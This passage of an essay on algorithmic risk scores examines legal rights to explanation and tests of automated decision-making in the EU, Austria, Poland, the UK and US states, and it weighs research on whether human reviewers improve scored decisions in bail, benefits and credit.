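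Infor.pl's *Algorytm decyduje o losie skazanych?* reports that the ministry refused the foundation's request and that the foundation challenged the refusal. But Marcin Wolny, who works for the foundation, says the ministry did not answer, according to Spider's Web's *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie*. The lawsuit supports his account, because the complaint that the foundation filed at the end of July 2026 was about the ministry's failure to act, not about a refusal. By 12 October the administrative court had not set a date for a hearing, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported. The ministry did not explain its silence to the newspaper.

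The foundation has a reasonable legal argument. In a 2021 case about software that assigns judges to cases, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that an algorithm is public information if it is strictly related to the functioning of a public authority. *Algorytm służący automatyzacji wyznaczania składów orzekających w sądach powszechnych jako informacja publiczna*, a legal commentary, endorses that ruling. A program that helps decide who leaves prison seems to fit the court's description well.

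The Prison Service, Służba Więzienna, has named two of PSORR's creators in an account of a conference, so the foundation overstates the secrecy when it says that information about who developed PSORR is not public. But knowing these names does not help a prisoner check his result.

The missing figures would settle a dispute about the scale. Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that no prisoner can score below 20%, although she is sure that some of her clients pose no risk. Paweł Kobes, a specialist in prison law, replies that the risk is never zero, partly because prison itself can corrupt people. Neither argument shows whether 20% is the right minimum. If 20% is meant as a probability, about one in five prisoners with the lowest score should reoffend, and the prison service could check that from its records. If it is only the bottom of a scale, a judge who reads it as a probability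 will overestimate the risk.

Polish judges receive a report with a written part as well as percentages. Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the prison division of a regional court in Opole, told Rzeczpospolita that the written part is often more valuable because it lists the data that staff entered. He sometimes sees a negative forecast alongside a positive opinion from the prison's governor, and then has to check what went into the system. He also weighs the facts differently for different crimes. A steady job matters greatly to him when a man has failed to pay child support, but much less when the man has insulted an officer. Huminiak can check the facts, but he cannot compare his weights with the ones the software used.

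### What a company must explain in the European Union

A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman, known in court as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to afford it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the resulting ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, provides the clearest right to an explanation. It sets out what CK was entitled to know under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

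The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court said that she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert said the company should also list other scores from the year around hers so that she could check whether this information was true.

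The EU court did not adopt that list. It held that a person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. If the score sent to CK differed from the one the phone operator had relied on, the company had to explain the difference.

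Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could say that an applicant with the same income but two more years at her address would have passed. This is useful to someone who thinks the lender has recorded her address wrongly, but it does not show whether time at an address predicts unpaid bills.

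The court also rejected Austria's rule that a trade secret normally overrides the right of access. A company that claims a secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance, and the person should not be refused all information.

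This procedure lets someone outside the company check whether the secret is real. That official could also compare the explanation with the actual calculation, which CK could not do. How well this works depends heavily on the official's expertise, though. The court did not specify how much weight to give a secret, so a cautious authority could still release very little.

CK, who was refused a cheap phone contract, has a firmer right to an explanation than Loomis had when a judge sentenced him to six years in prison, but her right also has limits. It applies only when the law treats a decision as automated, so it may not cover a score that officially only informs a person. The GDPR does not cover most work by police, criminal courts and prisons, which falls under a separate EU directive. The judgment therefore does not entitle Polish prisoners to see the weights behind PSORR.

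### What disclosure cannot do

A wrong entry is much easier to deal with when the weights are public, as they are for the PSA. The 21-year-old shoplifter in Dane County scored 5 for new arrest, partly because the records showed a pending charge. If a court had dismissed that charge a week before his arrest, removing its three points would lower his total from 7 to 4 and his score from 5 to 3, and the recommendation would change from cash bail to a signature bond. His lawyer could work this out by hand and show the judge. Rodríguez could not do the same for his disputed answer in New York, because the weights were secret.

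Even if every entry is correct, the shoplifter can use the published weights to check the sum, but not to learn how often people with his score are arrested again in his county. The PSA's weights were public throughout the Dane County trial, but researchers still had to follow defendants for two years to learn how weakly its scores predicted behaviour there.

Researchers can test the accuracy of a secret formula too, as in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, which covers four years of data from a jail in New Mexico. A county might reasonably prefer a secret formula that did well in an independent test, for its accuracy, over a published one that nobody had tested locally, but a defendant with a wrong entry in his file would prefer the published one.

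Publishing a score's weights does not correct its inputs. A defendant can see that an earlier conviction adds a point, but not whether he was convicted because police patrol his neighbourhood heavily. He also cannot see how much the judge relied on the score.

A pretrial hearing can be over in a few minutes. A lawyer has time to point out a wrong date of birth, but little time to argue that being under 23 should not be worth two points. The judge could not change the formula anyway, although she could decline to follow the recommendation.

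## When does the law treat the score itself as the decision?

If the law counts a credit score as an automated decision, a bank customer in the European Union who is refused credit can demand an explanation of the score and ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. If the score only informed a bank employee's decision, she may have neither right. An organisation can therefore avoid these duties by having someone approve every result, even if that person never changes one. Courts and legislators have tried to prevent this with several wordings, some of which depend on how much the score influenced the outcome and others on how well the person reviewed it.

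### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Another article entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

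Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person signs it, although a literal reading of the word would exclude it. A token human gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It was less clear what should happen when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

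SCHUFA, a German credit agency, collects data on consumers from financial firms and sells scores to lenders, but does not lend money itself. Nathan Genicot describes a dispute over one of its scores in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase the incorrect entries. SCHUFA replied that her score was 85.96%, described its method in general terms, and withheld the rest as a business secret. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse did not take her side, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to a company that had scored her but did not itself refuse the loan.

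On 7 December 2023, the EU court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored (case C-634/21). The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. As for the score's effect on the woman in the case, the court in Wiesbaden had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Austria's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), quotes the EU court's reasoning at length in a later ruling.

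The EU court also wanted to close a gap that could leave a customer without an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method. The bank would have to explain, but it generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The EU court had little evidence about what banks actually did. It took the phrase "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court, as it normally does with facts in such references, and did not examine any lending records. Like an agreement rate, the phrase does not show how many of the refused applicants the banks would have turned down anyway because of their debts and incomes. That number hardly matters when a bank automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off, but it matters a great deal when an official also reads a file.

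A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The only legislation that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was a section of Germany's data protection act, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether that section complied with EU law. The EU court left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### The scorer's objection

Under this test, the same score can count as a decision or only as information, depending on how the bank that buys it uses it. Genicot objects that the test will be hard to apply, because a credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data. At that point, the agency may not know whether a buyer will reject everyone below 90% or treat the score as one consideration among ten. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use the score in different ways.

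An agency could reduce this problem by asking its customers how they use the score, or by writing limits into its contracts, but it would still depend on their honesty. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, so that nobody would have to establish how it was used. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a person's credit score and the main factors that lowered it, for a reasonable fee, regardless of how anyone later uses the score. That approach works well for a right to information but less well for Article 22, which also restricts when an organisation may make the decision at all. A blanket rule would therefore restrict scores that nobody had relied on.

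### Austria's scores for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service planned to make its advisers use a scoring system from 1 January 2021. The system, called AMAS (from the German for "labour market chances assistance system"), used ten facts about a jobseeker, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, caring duties and earlier career, to estimate the person's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. It then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low chances, and a person's group would help determine the support they got.

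Under the service's guidelines, an adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision. The adviser could also consider motivation, debts, addiction and housing, which AMAS ignored. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority nevertheless prohibited the system unless the service found a proper legal basis for it. The authority argued that jobseekers could not enforce internal guidelines, and that advisers with shortened appointments might routinely adopt the computed result.

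A federal administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It reasoned that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that here the advisers made the final decision. Its evidence was the guidelines, instructions and training. Advisers would not have to use the score for another two weeks, so the court could not have examined how they behaved once it was compulsory. It also treated possible misuse by staff as separate from whether the system was lawful.

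The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and overturned this ruling two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that AMAS can be an automated decision even though advisers have the final say, since the bank also had the final say in SCHUFA. Formally separating the score from the choice it strongly influences is not enough to change that. Training might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

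This extends SCHUFA further than its reasoning strictly required. The EU court was worried that two companies could each refer a customer to the other, but Austria's employment service both calculated the score and employed the adviser, so a jobseeker would have known whom to ask. The extension is still sensible, because otherwise an agency could avoid Article 22 by building its own scoring system instead of buying one.

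The high court did not decide whether AMAS was decisive. It sent the case back for an oral hearing because, it said, the lower court had made no specific findings about what else advisers considered, how much weight they gave those other factors, or how they were supposed to use the result. If the score proved decisive, the service would need a law authorising it, and the high court saw no suitable provision in the act that governs the service.

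On 1 September 2025 the lower court again concluded that the advisers still make the decisions. That conclusion answers the high court's objection only to the extent that it is based on how strongly the score influences them. The guidelines already allowed advisers to overrule the score in 2020, and the high court had found that insufficient.

### A score with no decision to attach it to

Later Austrian rulings have made it harder for people to use the SCHUFA test. In one case, a man asked a credit agency in 2021 to explain its scoring. The data protection authority and the lower court both ruled in his favour before the case went to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which decided it on 11 June 2026.

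The evidence showed that a mail-order company had looked up the man's score on 14 April 2019. Such a company might check a score before letting a customer pay by instalments or after delivery, and a bad result could lead to an automatic refusal. Nobody had established whether the company refused him anything. The agency's lawyers asked whether a score counts as a decision if it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

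The high court agreed with the agency. Citing its own rulings from December 2025 and January and May 2026, it held that a person can demand an explanation only if the score played a decisive role in an actual decision that significantly affected them, and that the mere possibility of this is not enough. It set aside the lower court's judgment because that court had made no findings about any such decision.

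This follows from *SCHUFA*, where the status of the score depended on what a bank did with it. It also spares agencies from explaining scores that didn't affect a decision. But the man may not know whether the retailer rejected him at all or, if it did, whether the reason was his score or a limit on large orders, and the retailer holds the records. CK, the Austrian woman in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, knew that a phone company had turned her down after a credit check, but a shopper who is never offered payment by instalments on a website may not realise that there was a decision to challenge.

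### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital legislation. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The article would have listed the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The EU court already reads the article as a ban with the same three exceptions, so the new wording would have changed less than it appears to.

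The proposal's more important change would have allowed an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that a lender did not need to automate the decision on her application because its loan officers could have made it. The proposal would have removed that argument. It would have kept the word "solely", so courts could still have treated a score as a decision under SCHUFA, but lenders would have found it easier to justify such a decision.

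The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed this amendment from its first draft in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and the German news site netzpolitik.org reported it in *Datenschutz-Reform*. After several more drafts, the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* sets out the GDPR changes in that position and lists none to Article 22.

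The article therefore remains unchanged for now. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that. *Datenschutz-Reform* adds that the Commission has hinted at a larger reform of data protection after a general review of its digital laws.

Another part of the package could affect people with scores more directly. The Council's February draft would let an organisation refuse or charge for a request for personal data if it could demonstrate that the requester had an abusive intention. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. This matters for scores because someone who does not know what went into a score can hardly make a narrow request about it.

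### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered AI systems used as a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A substantial factor included output that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering it. Before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and its test is whether the technology is used to "materially influence" the decision.

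In their ordinary meaning, those words require more than the old definition did. If a landlord's assistant prints out a tenant's risk score and files it unread, the score was capable of altering the decision but did not influence it. The new wording is closer to what matters to the tenant, but influence is harder to prove, because the only direct evidence in a single case may be the assistant's own account of her thinking, as it was with Judge Horne in *Loomis*. Someone with records of many decisions could find better evidence, for instance by checking whether approvals fall sharply just below a cut-off.

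California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

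An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a decision, including a score that is a key factor in a person's judgement. The state's privacy agency dropped those words in 2025. A lender in California can therefore rely heavily on a score without triggering the rules, as long as a qualified employee actually considers the rest of the application.

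The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, so the score's influence matters as well as the reviewer's conduct. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes earlier restrictions by letting organisations make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that do so must inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only when there was no meaningful human involvement.

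### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only a preparatory task.

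The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A risk score does this, so an agency cannot claim the exemption on the grounds that a caseworker looks at the score before deciding anything. Software that sorts incoming letters into applications and appeals could still be exempt.

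It may be simpler to argue that the software is not an AI system under the Act's definition. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it might not apply to an office that adds up points from a committee's table, even if staff follow the total in every case.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human signs off on the decision, because the article does not contain the word "solely". It is narrower than the rights attached to Article 22 of the GDPR in that the affected person cannot use it to insist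 on a new decision.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the EU's Omnibus package postponed them. The EU adopted it on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay also covers the duty to design these systems for human oversight. A benefits claimant may get little from Article 86 before December 2027, because the article applies only to high-risk systems.

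### One caseworker, many answers

Suppose a caseworker handles 1,000 applications a year. Software scores each one and recommends refusing 100 and approving 900. She may override any recommendation and does so in 50 cases, or 5%.

We can learn little from that figure about how she treats the people whom the software recommends refusing. If all 50 overrides are approvals, she rejects half of the recommendations to refuse. If all 50 are refusals, she follows every recommendation to refuse and adds some refusals of her own. SCHUFA was about what happens to people with bad scores, so a court applying it should look at the 100 cases separately. It would find that a bad score always leads to refusal in the second situation, but is far from doing so in almost all cases in the first.

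A caseworker's override rate also doesn't show how carefully she works or how much the score affects her. Two caseworkers could have the same 5% override rate. One understands the score and reads and thinks about every file, but trusts the software a good deal. Without the score, she would have matched its recommendation in 70% of cases, so it raises her agreement rate by 25 percentage points. The other approves the software's result within seconds. Without the score, she would have matched it in 94% of cases, because her decision and the score would mostly depend on the same few facts. The score therefore raises her agreement rate by only one point.

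| Test | Careful reader, large effect | Quick signer, small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 under the 2018 guidelines | Not automated | Automated |
| SCHUFA: "draws strongly" | Probably automated | Unclear: refusals follow bad scores, but mostly would have anyway |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Doubtful |
| California: "substantially replace" | Not covered | Covered |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably not automated | Automated |
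| AI Act, Article 86: "on the basis of" | Right to an explanation | Right to an explanation |

The table assumes that each law applies to the caseworker's employer and that the applications are important enough to be covered. It also assumes that someone knows how much the score affects decisions, which is unlikely. To measure this, the agency would have to hide the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. A court will usually see only the override rate, the instructions to staff and perhaps the time they spend on each case. That evidence shows much more about how well staff review cases than about how much the score influences them, so the Californian and British tests are easier to apply.

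The careful reader's applicants have a good reviewer, but for about a quarter of them the outcome may depend on a formula that neither of those tests gives them a right to question. The SCHUFA and Colorado tests would probably protect them. However, an influence test may not cover the quick signer's employer, even though the signer would not notice if the software had mixed up two applicants' files. A law that applied if either condition was met would protect both groups of applicants, but it would also cover a large share of ordinary office work.

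Wisconsin's test in *Loomis* is whether the score was "determinative". Either caseworker would probably pass it if she stated other reasons for each decision, and the one who signs quickly could copy those reasons from the file in a minute.

### Which of these laws reach police and courts

A 2016 directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police, criminal courts and prisons. Its Article 11 also prohibits significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing unless legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. SCHUFA concerned only the GDPR, but the wording is so similar that a court could well apply the same test to the directive. VioGén would then be an obvious system to challenge, since Spanish officers seldom change its risk levels. A woman it rated "low" risk could argue that the score itself had decided how much protection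 she got.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help police assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and systems that help the authorities assess the risk of reoffending. From December 2027, prisoners with a score from a system such as Catalonia's RisCanvi may therefore be able to ask what part the score played in a decision about them, unless another law restricts that right. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so most of the instruments used on people after an arrest or conviction would probably be permitted.

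In the United Kingdom, the 2025 Act applies the same test of meaningful involvement to police forces and prisons through a parallel set of rules.

The American laws offer defendants very little, because California's regulations bind businesses and Colorado's law protects consumers. If software rejects a Californian's application for a flat and nobody reviews the result, he can ask how the software reached it. If a judge in the same state keeps him in jail after seeing a risk score, he has to rely instead on the constitution and the ordinary law of criminal procedure.

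## What makes human control over a scored decision real?

Many laws require a person to make the final decision, which lets that person correct a score but doesn't ensure that the corrections are right. Suppose software recommends the right outcome in 80 of 100 cases, and an official rejects ten of its recommendations at random. On average, eight of those ten were right and two were wrong, so the number of right decisions falls from 80 to 74. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides improve decisions overall only when more than half of the rejected recommendations were wrong.

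### The case against relying on a human decider

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, studied 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that give people a role in algorithmic decisions. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials have discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it. The policies rarely cited evidence that people can perform the role they are given.

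Green argues that people mostly cannot exercise real control over scored decisions, because they are poor at telling good predictions from bad ones and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Some official guidance suggests that a decision may count as automated if staff hardly ever disagree with the software. An agency could avoid that label by encouraging staff to override the software more often, even if their overrides were no better than random.

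He also argues that these rules make flawed tools look safe. An agency can promote an algorithm as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that the staff have the last word. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its jobseeker algorithm but also called it a mere "second opinion". Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an instrument that is so unreliable that officials must often override it. He criticises *Loomis* on the same grounds, because the court passed its own doubts about COMPAS on to judges through written cautions.

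Green's argument about agencies is more convincing than his claim about people. Allegheny County's hotline workers resisted wrong scores, and following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in Dane County imposed. Human review also seems to have helped in Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when somebody reviewed them, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But a process in which 44% of reviewed accusations are wrong needs more than a reviewer, which supports Green's view of what agencies should do.

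A human decider can also shield an institution from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, that person takes the blame despite having little control over it. One of the paper's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of that water, and the operators had inferred it from a misleading reading on another tank.

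Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars. With risk scores, blame can also shift from the person to the score, since Kentucky's judges may have used the recommendation to protect themselves from criticism for releasing people.

Following the software doesn't always protect officials, though. Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software wrongly matched him. Green reports that the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief's own department had chosen to use a system he admitted was usually wrong. In Spain, by contrast, the family of Stefany González Escarraman won a verdict against the state after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. So courts can hold the institution responsible even when an official has signed off on the score.

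### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues object that legislators add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without saying what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at", an old engineering phrase for dividing up work. The trap is to assume that the strengths of each will add up, when working with software changes what the person does and can produce new kinds of mistakes. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide.

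They list nine roles a person might have. The table shows those most relevant to risk scores and what each seems to require.

| Role | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | Access to the inputs, and the power to change the result |
| Allowing for unusual circumstances | Facts that the formula leaves out, and the power to act on them |
| Giving reasons | An understanding of how the software reached its result |
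| Treating the person scored with respect | Time to listen |
| Answering for the outcome | Authority, information, judgement and time |
| Slowing the process down | A duty to approve each case |

Some of the other roles, such as preserving jobs or showing that somebody has responded to a concern, have little to do with the person scored. An agency that needs someone to correct mistakes may therefore end up with someone who can only pass on the result.

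The list also suggests a reply to Green. A judge can hear a defendant and give him reasons even if she predicts no better than a formula. She may also override a score without disputing it. Suppose she normally detains people whose risk is above 30%, and a defendant with a 35% risk is the only carer for a sick child. She may release him because detention would do unusual harm. A researcher who counted only new arrests could record this as a bad override. Virginia's judges may have been making a similar choice when they gave lighter sentences to young defendants with high scores.

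Another reason to keep a human decider is that somebody has to answer for the decision. A higher court can ask a judge for reasons and overturn her ruling, and in many American states voters can remove her. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had a real chance to decide well. A bail judge may have only a few minutes and a score she cannot check. If she does not know how the software reached its result, her explanation may be little more than a justification made up afterwards.

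People may find such a decision more acceptable anyway. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A judge's presence could therefore reassure a defendant even if the judge had checked nothing, which is what worries Green.

### The case for letting the score decide more

Some economists have the opposite worry, that human discretion wastes good predictions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. Depending on the policy, the algorithm could have either reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

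The simulation had to deal with the selective labels problem. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. They can simulate jailing the ten with the highest risk scores, then count how many of the remaining 80 got into trouble. If that number is lower than the number among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm's selections were better than the strict judge's.

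This comparison doesn't show how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about how much the judges knew beyond the data. They chose bail partly because the law required these judges to consider only how defendants would behave, so there was less reason to think the judges had other aims. The gains remained when they allowed for judges caring about defendants' jobs or marriages, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

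According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, "crime" in this study mainly means failing to appear in court, so a 24.7% reduction would not mean a quarter fewer robberies. The algorithm was also more complex than the instruments most courts use, and nobody could override it in the simulation. A court that gave judges the algorithm's predictions as advice would probably get only part of the benefit.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm decide where such mistakes occurred was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether letting it make every decision was better depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct. This supports a narrower conclusion than the original simulation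 did, namely that an algorithm should take over some of the predictions that judges get wrong.

The study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues provides more direct evidence about overrides. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge would not look worse than the algorithm merely for being more lenient. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not easily defend their overrides as serving other aims.

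The weaker judges seem to have reacted to information that was of little use in assessing the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they were much more likely to detain other defendants who appeared to be low risk. These extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

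Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits every judge, because about 10% of them improved on the algorithm. A court could give those judges more freedom and restrict the rest. But that group is only about six judges, and a defendant's chance of a full hearing would depend on which judge he got. Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching the other judges what the best ones look for, but did not test whether that works.

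### The case for using no score

Some critics want courts to stop using risk scores altogether, and not only because of the errors. In the earlier example, detaining everyone flagged "high risk" would jail nearly four people who would not be violent for each one who would. Better human review and perfect calibration would not change that, and the score would still come from records that partly reflect where police patrol. Green adds that effective oversight could make such a system harder to abolish, because it would look well supervised.

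Green wants governments to draw "red lines" around uses of algorithms that violate basic rights, as several American cities have done for facial recognition and predictive policing. He would not ban other uses outright, but would make agencies justify each one.

Judges still predict when they have no score, and the New York data suggest that many of them do it badly. Critics can reply that legislators could require fewer predictions. New York's bail law, for example, made judges release people facing certain charges without anybody calculating a risk. Such a rule is easy to understand and to enforce on appeal, but it treats a defendant who has missed five court dates like one who has missed none. Judges must also still predict, without help, in cases where they can detain someone. The argument for abolishing scores is therefore stronger where legislators are willing to limit detention directly,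 or where the local score adds little to what judges already know.

### Changing what the official sees

An official can record a provisional judgement before seeing the score and revise it afterwards. This should reduce anchoring, because the official's first estimate is made without the number. It should also make it harder to skip the file and copy the software's answer. Green cites experiments in which this kind of sequence improved people's decisions, including one he ran with Chen. The participants in that experiment were lay people with no caseload. People may also stick to their first answer even when the score is right.

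The written record would also show what the official intended before seeing the score. If Judge Horne had noted a provisional sentence for Loomis before looking at the COMPAS report, the appeal court could have compared it with the final one. An agency could estimate how often the score changes decisions by counting the cases where the provisional and final ones differ. The estimate would be rough, because officials who know a score is coming may put less thought into the provisional decision, and those who fear an appeal may choose it strategically.

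Showing uncertainty is meant to stop officials from treating a score as more exact than it is. Suppose a judge who detains people above a 30% risk sees an estimate of 21% for a man, based on 60 offences among 285 people. The 95% range runs from about 16% to 26%, all below her threshold, so the statistical uncertainty gives her no reason to detain him. If the estimate were 20%, based on 8 offences among 40 people, the range would run from about 8% to 32%, and she should give more weight to whatever else she knows about him. A report could also state how many answers were missing, information that judges in the Basque Country don't get with the police score.

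It is less clear that officials would use such ranges well. In an experiment described earlier, people remained confident in an algorithm after learning its error rates. No one seems to have tested uncertainty ranges with judges or caseworkers. A range also covers only the group's rate, so it would not help a judge notice that a clerk had entered someone else's convictions.

A court could also withhold the score where it doesn't improve decisions. This deals with anchoring, blame and selective adherence, because the judge has no score to react to. The best rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found for Dane County would have withheld the score for everyone except a small high-scoring group, with a modest estimated gain.

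That gain comes from a calculation on past cases, and no court has tested the rule on new ones. Judges would also soon learn the rule, and they would then know that a defendant with a printout was in the high-scoring group and one without was not. To avoid this, the court would have to withhold the PSA from whole types of case that judges can already identify, such as all shoplifting charges, which might reduce the benefit.

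### Checking the decision from outside

An agency can look for selective adherence by logging every score, decision and reason, and then reviewing the records together. A review of 500 files might show that a caseworker ignores "low" scores mainly when the family is Black, which a single file can't show. Agencies already use versions of this safeguard, including written reasons and a supervisor's approval, but Green lists both among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Allegheny's experience shows only that an approval rule does not stop workers from overriding wrong scores. Angelova and colleagues cite a related study of hiring, in which managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse employees. An agency needs records to find out whether its own staff show a similar pattern.

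Asking decision-makers for reasons in a random sample of all cases, instead of only when they override the score, would avoid making agreement the easier choice.

Reviewers also need to account for mistakes that don't appear in the records. Suppose a judge releases 100 people against advice and detains another 100 against advice, and she is wrong about 20 in each group. Her file will show the 20 failed releases but none of the 20 needless detentions. A supervisor who counts visible failures will tell her to release fewer people, although she was equally accurate in both groups. To judge her fairly, the court would need to compare her with judges who received similar cases, as in the study of 62 judges, and have enough cases to separate skill from luck.

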